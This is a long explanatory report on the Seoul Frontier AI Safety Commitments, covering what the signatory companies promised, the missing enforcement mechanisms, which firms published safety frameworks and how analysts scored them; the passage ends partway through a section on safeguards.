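# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: what companies promised, who checks, and what follows a breach

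## What did the companies promise in Seoul, and what would enforcing it take?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI developers about severe risks from their most advanced models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen organisations signed initially, and four more joined in February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The framework has to include thresholds, the points at which the company would regard a severe risk as intolerable unless mitigated. Signatories also made a pause commitment not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

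The Seoul commitments consist of a preamble and eight numbered undertakings. They are not legally binding, and no clause appoints an inspector or sets a penalty for a breach. Much of the argument over whether the commitments have worked is about these omissions.

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. All 28 governments present signed a non-binding declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Several developers also agreed to let the UK government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

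Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit six months later, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments signed their own agreements there, separate from the companies' pledge. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to a general statement on cooperation, which the Australian Government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the second day, ministers from 27 nations and the EU agreed to work out shared risk thresholds. They said severe risks could come from AI systems that meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or that can evade human oversight. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would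 work together on where risks become severe.

China had signed the Bletchley declaration but did not sign the Seoul one, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI policy. A Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, did join the companies' pledge, and the UK government named it among the first sixteen signatories in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Nine of the sixteen are based in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other six were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

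The UK government added four companies to the list of signatories on Friday, 7 February 2025, when it amended its official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) reported the same day that they were NVIDIA and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. Signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the AI Action Summit in Paris, which opened the following Monday.

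For some signatories, the main promise was not new. Developers began publishing such policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks by the time of the summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes those three as the inspiration for the pledge. Seoul added a common list of contents, a due date and a much wider group of companies. In November 2025, eight of the twenty companies had still published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

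### The preamble

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI laws and policies. In the opening sentence, the signatories undertake to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, in line with a set of voluntary commitments. They also undertake to demonstrate how they have done this by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks. The framework is therefore both a company's statement of what it intends to do and its evidence that it has done it. A statement of intent is weak evidence of conduct, and only commitment VII adds a duty to report on how the company has put the commitments into practice.

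The update clause says that the signatories' approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing, and it commits a company that changes its approach to publishing the change and its reasons. It sets no other condition, such as outside consent, a notice period or a minimum standard for the revised framework. In reactions the UK government collected for its announcement, Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, counted flexibility among the pledge's merits.

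The preamble ends with a list of current best practices that the signatories affirm they will implement:

- red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by both staff and outsiders, aimed at severe and novel threats
- work toward sharing information
- investment in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, to protect model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model
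- incentives for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities
- tools that let users tell whether sound or images came from an AI system
- public reports on what a model can do, where it falls short, and which uses are suitable
- priority for research on the risks that frontier AI poses to society
- use of frontier AI on the world's greatest challenges

Developers usually report a model's capabilities and limits publicly in a model card, a document about the model and its safety tests (some developers call a longer version a system card). The list is separate from the eight numbered commitments, and some of its items are much easier to check than others. An outsider can see whether a company published a model card at launch. "To work toward information sharing" is harder to check, because almost any company could say it is doing so.

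### Commitments I to V: assessing and limiting risk

The document groups the eight commitments under three outcomes. The first, covering commitments I to V, is that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks. The main duties begin with "They will", but many of their details use the weaker "should", and several include "as appropriate".

In commitment I, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. An assessment should consider the model's capabilities, the setting in which the company develops and deploys it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable use and misuse. It should also consider, again "as appropriate", the results of internal and external evaluations, such as those by independent evaluators or the company's home government. A company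 that ran all its tests itself could therefore still argue that it had met the commitment.

Under commitment II, each company sets its thresholds, checks whether a model has crossed one, and monitors how close its models are to doing so. The company should set the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", and align them with relevant international agreements that its home government has joined. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. These last two duties are among the easiest in the pledge to verify, because any reader can look for the explanation and examples in the company's framework. It is much harder to judge whether the thresholds are sensible, and the commitment leaves that judgment to the company.

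In Commitment III, each company promises to describe how it will find and apply measures that keep risks within its thresholds. These measures include changes to the model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights, because a thief who obtains the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Commitment IV covers what a company does when a model reaches a threshold. The company sets out explicit processes in advance, under which it continues to develop and deploy the model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and the companies assess it themselves. "In the extreme", where no safeguard can bring the risks back under the thresholds, signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This pause commitment is the strongest sentence in the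 document, with no "as appropriate" to soften it. Because it covers development as well as release, a company could have to stop work on a model that no customer has ever used.

A hypothetical case shows how the first four commitments fit together. Suppose a company's framework sets the threshold for intolerable risk at a model that gives someone with little training real help in making a biological weapon (II). Before releasing a new model, the company tests it and finds that it can give such help (I). The company trains the model to refuse these requests, adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and tightens security around the weights (III). It then assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable (IV). If it is, the company releases the model. If it isn't, and no further safeguard would help, the company stops. The company itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests, picks the safeguards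 and decides whether they are good enough.

In Commitment V, companies promise to keep investing in getting better at assessing risks, defining thresholds and judging whether mitigations work. They also promise to contribute to emerging best practice and international standards, and to take these into account. The commitment doesn't specify how much money or how many staff this requires, so a breach would be hard to demonstrate unless a company stopped the work altogether.

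### Commitments VI to VIII: accountability and transparency

The second outcome, accountability, contains a single commitment. Under commitment VI, companies promise to adhere to commitments I to V, partly by maintaining and reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks and by assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources. Because these frameworks are internal, a company can satisfy the commitment by making one of its executives answerable to its board, and the commitment doesn't make the company answerable to anyone else.

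The third outcome is appropriate transparency to external actors, including governments. Under Commitment VII, companies are to tell the public how they are implementing the first six commitments. They may withhold information whose release would increase risk, and sensitive commercial information where the harm of disclosure would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The text does not name anyone to weigh the harm against the benefit, so in practice the company holding the information decides. Computer Weekly pointed out this limit on the day of the announcement. Companies should still share, "as appropriate", the more detailed material with trusted actors, including their home government or a body it appoints.

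Commitment VIII is the only one devoted to outside scrutiny. In it, companies promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework, and their adherence to it. They promise only an explanation, and the words "if at all" allow a company to answer that nobody outside it takes part. Even that answer would be of some use, since it would put on record that the company checks its own work.

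### The definitions at the end

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the document defines at its end as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the leading models improve, so a signatory whose best model lags well behind them could argue that it has no frontier AI and that most of the pledge does not yet apply to it.

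A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For eleven of the twenty signatories, that is the United States. The two governments that announced the pledge, South Korea and Britain, are in a weaker position under its terms. South Korea is the home government of Naver and Samsung. No signatory has its headquarters in Britain, although Google's AI unit, Google DeepMind, is based in London. The British government publishes the text and keeps the list of signatories, but it is no signatory's home government, and home governments are the ones with which companies are most clearly expected to share confidential detail. A company could still choose to share such detail with Britain as another trusted actor.

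Companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards, deployment context, or other relevant factors. A company that sets a risk threshold, such as a maximum probability of some disaster, can in principle compare it directly with the risk that remains after safeguards. A capability threshold doesn't allow that comparison, because a filter, for example, makes a dangerous capability harder to reach but doesn't remove it from the model. A company that has crossed a capability threshold therefore needs a second standard to decide when its safeguards are sufficient, and the pledge doesn't provide one.

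The final sentence reads: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This is the closest the document comes to requiring that the promises be measurable, and it rules out, at least in spirit, a threshold so vague that no evidence could show a breach. But it does not specify who should be able to make the assessment, so a threshold that only the company's own staff can test, with data that only they hold, would arguably meet it.

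Some who praised the pledge at its launch expected more to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, saw the pledge as a foundation for national laws. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, told the UK government he expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. In April, Politico had reported that three of the four developers that promised pre-release access at Bletchley had yet to provide it. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves"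 and gave no date.

### What an enforcement loop is

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2012) treats safety as a problem of control. On her account, losses occur when the people and machines responsible for keeping a system within safe limits fail to enforce those limits. A broken part may be involved, but the analyst mainly asks why the controls that should have contained the problem did not.

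Leveson gives four conditions for controlling any process: the controller must have a goal, be able to act on the process, be able to observe its state, and have a model of the process to interpret what it observes and predict what its actions will do. For a thermostat, these are a set temperature, a switch for the heater, a sensor, and a rule about what happens to the room when the heater is on. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) draws the same arrangement as a loop, in which a controller sends control actions down to a controlled process and feedback travels back up.

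Organisations also form loops of this kind, one above another. In Leveson's scheme for a regulated American industry, legislators constrain regulators, regulators constrain companies, and managers constrain engineers and operators. Higher levels send down laws, standards and instructions, and receive inspection results, incident reports and audits from below. Control can fail at any level, for example because nobody is responsible for a limit, the instructions are wrong, people ignore them, or those who could fix a problem never hear about it.

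The same scheme can describe a promise by a company. The process under control is the company's work of developing and releasing AI models. The enforcement loop has four parts: a measurable standard (Leveson's goal), someone charged with checking it (her controller), information that reaches the checker (feedback), and a consequence that corrects a breach (the control action). Her condition that the controller have a model of the process means that the checker has to understand AI development well enough to tell a sound safety test from a poor one.

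A loop can look complete even when one part is defective. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators had an indication that a valve had moved, but the signal showed only that the valve had received power. A published safety framework is similarly ambiguous because it shows that a company has written a policy but not whether anyone follows it. Leveson and Thomas describe another defect, in which feedback goes to people who have no power to act on it.

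Researchers already apply this method to the governance of AI. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) used it to study a Dutch city's public register of algorithms, focusing on the entry for a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. They worked with eight participants from the municipality, civil society groups and municipal ombudsman offices to map who controls what. They found hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including people's inability to contest a wrongful decision. The study is small and its subject is far from frontier AI, but it bears on commitment VII because disclosure contributes to accountability when it reaches someone who can understand it and has the standing to respond.

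Commercial aviation has all four parts of the loop. The standard is that every aircraft must be airworthy before delivery, and in the United States the checker is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency can let a manufacturer certify its own aircraft, and it can withdraw that permission. It took over approvals of Boeing's 737 Max in 2019, after the second of two crashes, and ended the company's right to certify its own 787s in 2022 because of quality problems. After a panel flew off a 737 Max in midair in January 2024, it also limited how many of the jets Boeing could build each month. The agency later relaxed these measures in steps, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. From September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors took weekly turns at the final safety checks, which let the FAA compare the company's findings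 with its own. The findings were similar, and in July 2026 the agency gave Boeing back full responsibility for certifying both aircraft. It had meanwhile raised the monthly limit from 38 jets to 47. The penalties restricted Boeing's authority and output, and Boeing could get them eased by satisfying the FAA.

Leveson says her scheme does not require the checker to be a government, only that responsibility be distributed appropriately. Industry associations, insurers, courts and unions can also act as controllers. She thinks it much better for a company's own management to take responsibility, since it directly controls design and operations, and she wants government to step in where companies are unwilling or unable to do so. Her account of time lags also offers a reason to let developers set their own thresholds. Official standards can take years to write, and when technology is changing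 fast, the people closest to the work may have to adapt the rules themselves. But she says those who delegate in this way must spell out the criteria for decisions and get feedback on how well others are carrying them out. Investigators of the losses of two Mars spacecraft and a Milstar military satellite all found that a poor transition from close oversight to looser supervision had contributed.

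In these terms, the pledge describes an internal loop fairly fully and an enforcement loop only in fragments. In the internal loop, management sets a threshold, staff test the model against it and report the results, and management halts the model if it has to. The enforcement loop would operate from outside the company if management set no threshold, ignored the results or released the model anyway. The table compares the wording of the pledge with the four parts of the enforcement loop.

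| Part of the loop | What the pledge contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable standard | Thresholds that each company sets for itself (II); a closing note that a breach should be possible to assess | Partly present |
| Someone charged with checking | Companies assess their own models (I, II, IV) and explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" (VIII) | No appointed checker |
| Information that reaches the checker | Public reporting with two exceptions, and more detail for trusted actors "as appropriate" (VII) | Partly promised |
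| Consequence that corrects a breach | A duty on the company to halt a model (IV), with no provision for a company that fails to do so | No consequence |

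## Which signatories published a safety framework, and when?

Publishing a safety framework is the easiest of the Seoul promises to check. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one, according to METR. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two, Magic and NVIDIA, signed in February 2025. IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR does not count as frameworks for severe risk. The other six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

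The deadline for publishing a framework was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The table lists the first version of each company's framework, even where a later one has replaced it.

| Signatory | Country | Framework | First published | Met the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Yes |
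| Google | United States | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | United States | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon | United States | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Yes |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | United States | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft) | With a draft only |
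| Cohere | Canada | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Exact day unconfirmed |
| Naver | South Korea | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Magic | United States | AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| NVIDIA | United States | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| IBM | United States | Governance summary, not counted by METR | 7 February 2025 | No |
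| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | On-device AI framework, not counted by METR | February 2025 | No |
| Mistral AI | France | None as of June 2026 | – | No |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | China | None as of June 2026 | – | No |
| 01.AI | China | None as of late 2025 | – | No |
| MiniMax | China | None as of late 2025 | – | No |
| Inflection AI | United States | None as of late 2025 | – | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None as of late 2025 | – | No |

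The dates for the first five companies come from METR's index of published policies. A METR website entry dated 8 February 2025, two days before the summit, lists those five along with Amazon, G42 and xAI. Cohere, Naver, Magic and NVIDIA all appear in METR's March report, so any that missed the deadline did so by a few weeks at most. xAI had only a draft at that point and finished its framework later in 2025.

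METR's list included the same twelve companies in March and December 2025. No signatory that had missed the deadline published a framework in between.

Evidence for 2026 is thinner. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, grades nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June. It lists Z.ai and Mistral as signatories that still had no published framework. There is no later dated evidence on either company, so it is unconfirmed whether they published one between June and December 2026. For the other four, the latest evidence is the late-2025 version of METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

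Companies that already had frameworks kept revising them. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by November 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and Meta now uses the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts range from six to fourteen, mostly because the people counting asked different questions. One difference is which companies they included. METR lists frameworks for ten of the original sixteen signatories and twelve of the full twenty. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the frameworks, also covers twelve developers.

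The lowest count comes from The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that monitors technology companies. It graded the original sixteen signatories on whether they had kept every part of the promise and announced on 19 February that ten had not. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, reports from the same assessment that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

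These figures are compatible with METR's, since six and four make ten, the number of original signatories with a framework on METR's list. The Midas Project named Meta and xAI among the ten companies that fell short in some respect, though both had published something by then. METR's count is therefore better for checking whether a document exists. The Midas Project's count also reflects a judgment about quality, and depends on how strictly one reads the pledge.

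Counting IBM and Samsung gives the highest total, fourteen of the twenty signatories, or twelve of the original sixteen. At most eight of those sixteen had published by December 2024, because Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Samsung all published in February 2025 and four others had still published nothing by late 2025. Some summaries wrongly give twelve for December 2024.

### The IBM and Samsung documents

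In March 2025, METR said in a footnote that IBM and Samsung had published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments, but its later index lists them separately from the twelve. There, METR says that IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung's framework concerns on-device AI, meaning AI that runs on a phone or household appliance.

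IBM clearly meant *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), issued three days before the deadline, as an answer to the pledge. It says that the company signed the commitments and that its governance framework "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". But signatories pledged to set thresholds, and METR objects that a description of how a company governs AI in general does not address severe risks.

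Samsung is on the British government's list of signatories, but its *AI Safety Framework* does not address the subject of the frontier commitments. The framework is about consumer electronics, and it aims to address users' privacy, system reliability and malicious attacks. Samsung may not have written it to meet the frontier commitments, since the company's *AI Ethics* page presents it as fulfilling Samsung's promises under the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a separate pledge that companies made in Seoul the same month.

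### The companies that published nothing

Two of the six, Inflection AI and 01.AI, had moved away from building the most advanced models. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, two months before Inflection signed the pledge. In early 2025, around the time 01.AI signed, its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said the company would stop training the largest models. Since the pledge covers only frontier AI, either company could argue that it had nothing to write a framework about. This is inferred from their circumstances, and neither has given it as a reason.

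NVIDIA's example weakens the excuse, since a company outside the frontier can evidently still publish a framework without much harm to its business. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), the company's framework, states that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models at the time, and then sets out how it would assess one. The framework counts a model as frontier only if it exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, while the pledge also includes models that match them.

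None of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework by late 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggested in January 2025 that more Chinese signatures at the Paris summit could help companies in different countries move toward common practices. MiniMax and 01.AI signed days before the summit.

Chinese developers must already follow domestic rules. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI that could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Providers must show, among other things, that a model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and is adequately reliable. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, including content safety, commercial fairness and individual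 rights. A company that has to meet these requirements may see little use in also writing a safety framework for the British and South Korean governments.

But the rules differ in scope from the pledge. They mainly address harmful content and security, and the same paper recommends that Chinese regulators start requiring frameworks with thresholds for catastrophic risk. A Chinese template for such a framework has been available to Z.ai since July 2025, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published one for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Z.ai for deferring entirely to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced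 AI.

Mistral has no comparable domestic explanation, but it has defended its general approach. After the institute's reviewers gave it the lowest score of the nine developers, Mistral replied in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the grading penalises open-source work. Its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Mistral said this lets businesses decide how to adapt and deploy a model and add the safety controls their setting requires. It also said that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk, and that open models are the check on it because outsiders can examine them.

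The point about concentrated power is serious, and Axios noted that the institute has long favoured aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But Mistral was responding to a poor grade, and its statement does not explain why it has not published the framework it promised. Openness may even make the framework more useful. Simkin and colleagues observe of NVIDIA's own downloadable models that a developer has fewer ways to reduce risk once others can download a model. The decision before release, which a framework is supposed to govern, then matters more. Customers can add controls for their own uses, but someone who wants to misuse the model has no reason to add any.

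Mistral may have an unpublished framework. It has signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which commits providers to set up a safety framework before they put their most capable models on the market. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks, so an unpublished one would still fall short of that commitment.

No comparable explanation is on record for the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi. Its location can't be the obstacle, since G42 is also based there and published on time.

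### Developers that never signed

Several of China's best-known developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published a framework by June 2026 either, according to the Future of Life Institute. Both joined a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, in December 2024, along with Baidu, ByteDance and thirteen other companies. Signatories promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment found the pledge's wording close to Seoul's on red-teaming, openness about what models can do and setting up internal safety bodies. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version that added a promise to assess the risks of misuse in frontier fields.

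DeepSeek, which has not signed the Seoul pledge, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but has not disclosed the results. If so, it has done some of the work the pledge asks for, but outsiders cannot judge how well.

Signing is also a poor indicator of a company's wider safety record. Alibaba, which never signed, scored 0.87 out of 4.3 in the institute's index. Two signatories scored lower, Mistral at 0.33 and xAI at 0.65, even though xAI has published a framework.

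### How much of this did the pledge cause?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks by the time of the summit, so the pledge could have prompted at most nine of the twelve. Google DeepMind published its framework in the same month as the summit, so preparations for Seoul may have affected the timing, but the company wrote it before making the promise. The true number is probably lower than nine, because Magic and NVIDIA signed only three days before the deadline and may well have written their frameworks before they signed.

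The timing is the best evidence that the pledge mattered. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, xAI and IBM all published within about a week of the Paris summit, nine months after signing. That cluster is hard to explain without the summit deadline. Amazon also described its framework as consistent with its endorsement of the commitments made in Korea. The pledge seems at least to have determined when several companies published, and it may have determined whether some published at all.

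The dates cannot show what these companies would have done without the pledge. METR had introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the three most prominent developers had adopted it before the pledge, so others might have followed on their own, perhaps later. All twelve companies on METR's list are signatories, but the pledge may not be the reason they published, since companies already inclined to publish a framework would also have been more willing to promise one.

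Among China's leading developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. These records list no framework from any of the five, so signing made no visible difference there. Five companies under one government are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the pledge led companies to publish mainly when they had other reasons to, such as competitors that had already done so.

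From 2026, it is harder to tell whether a company published a framework because of the Seoul pledge. A California law that took effect on 1 January requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller versions that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since issued to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. If one of those developers had first published a framework in 2026, there would be much less reason to credit the pledge.

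## How closely do the published frameworks match the pledge?

Most of the twelve published frameworks contain the parts that companies pledged to include, but the wording often leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its promise. Only half set conditions for halting both the development and deployment of a dangerous model. Most also define thresholds with words such as "meaningful", which the company itself interprets.

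The pledge included no method for grading frameworks. The closest substitute was a UK AI Safety Institute paper, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025). It summarised what companies, governments and researchers thought an effective framework should contain, under three headings: risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. The first two correspond roughly to commitments I to V, and governance to much of VI to VIII. The paper appeared on 5 February 2025, five days before the deadline and two days after Meta had published its framework, too late to have much influence on the first versions. It is not binding, although signatories promised in commitment V to take emerging best practice into account.

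### What the frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and recorded which common elements each one contains. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the framework. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine address when or how often the company will test its models. Seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, since a weak test can make a model look safer than it is. On the pause commitment, nine frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

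METR's counts show whether a clause exists but don't measure its quality. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on how fully they set out the practices of high-risk industries. The table shows SaferAI's overall scores beside the three elements from METR's comparison that matter most for thresholds and the pause.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
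|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
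| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Six companies have all three elements. They also have the six highest scores, with Amazon tied with Microsoft, so two quite different methods produce a similar order. In commitment IV, signatories promised not to develop a model whose risks they cannot contain, and not to deploy one. By METR's reading, six of the twenty signatories had included both promises in a framework by the end of 2025.

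The three companies without capability thresholds have not necessarily broken commitment II, because the pledge also allows thresholds based on risk estimates or other factors. NVIDIA scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, and Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high. Such a scale satisfies the commitment only if the company also states which rating it would refuse to accept.

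Of the twelve frameworks, Cohere's matches the pledge least closely. It deals mainly with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of models acting autonomously because it considers research on them methodologically immature. That is an arguable scientific position, but the signatories promised a framework focused on severe risks, and Cohere's has neither capability thresholds nor a condition for stopping.

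### How SaferAI scored them

SaferAI used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. Within each group, SaferAI gave more weight to the criteria it thought more important.

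A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject and 10% if it barely mentions it. It scores 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a moderately detailed one with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, and 90% or 100% for something close to exemplary. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and a second scored governance. Two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

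The overall scores run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and no company reached 50% in any of the four groups. The scores do not measure how well companies kept the Seoul commitments, so a low score is not in itself a breach. SaferAI calls its criteria an aspirational benchmark, and some of them cover measures that no signatory promised, such as a central risk department or a maximum acceptable risk stated as a probability.

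A high score would not prove compliance either. SaferAI read only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers, partly because companies publish such different amounts. A careful company would therefore score badly if its framework were terse, and a company with an excellent framework would score well even if it ignored it. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, whether or not it is set at a sensible level. SaferAI discloses a possible conflict of interest, having helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

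Many individual criteria do overlap with the pledge, and they are more informative than the totals.

### Assessment and thresholds: commitments I and II

Under commitment I, companies assess risk throughout a model's life. Anthropic's framework calls for evaluations at fixed intervals and when computing power increases by a set amount, and it received full marks for this. Naver promises to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance grows sixfold, and scored 90%. Seven companies scored 10% or less. METR credits nine frameworks with addressing the timing of tests, so at least four of those must do so without a regular schedule.

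The quality of the tests varies just as much. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how it draws out a model's abilities, while five companies scored 0% because they showed no awareness that a test should match what a determined attacker could do.

Commitment II has other requirements besides thresholds, and companies do best at giving examples of intolerable situations. Meta's 2025 framework lists scenarios under each catastrophic outcome, including one in which small groups with modest skills can reliably do complex biology lab work. xAI describes five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon, the most detailed account of its kind in any of the frameworks.

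Some companies also quantify the harm they want to prevent. xAI sets the level at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The pledge allows a difference this large because it lets each company set its own threshold.

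Neither definition includes a probability, so neither distinguishes a model with a one-in-ten chance of contributing to such a disaster from one with a one-in-a-million chance. SaferAI looked for a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company is willing to accept, and found none that combined severity with probability. Meta scored highest on this subject, at 22%.

The explanations of how companies chose their thresholds are weaker still. OpenAI and Meta give criteria for deciding which risks to cover, such as that a risk must be plausible, severe and new. But no company documents how it decided what level of risk to tolerate, and SaferAI gave almost all of them 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input on the question. SaferAI's criteria on this point are nearly the same as the pledge's, and almost every framework falls short of both. Companies may have consulted governments privately,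 but signatories also said that thresholds should come with an explanation of how they were chosen.

### Safeguards and the pause: commitments III and IV

In commitment III, companies promised to explain how they will keep risks within their thresholds. The frameworks list many safeguards but often don't link them to the thresholds. Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Cohere mention measures such as refusing harmful requests and monitoring outputs, but don't specify which apply at which capability level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest on safeguards against misuse, with 40% each.

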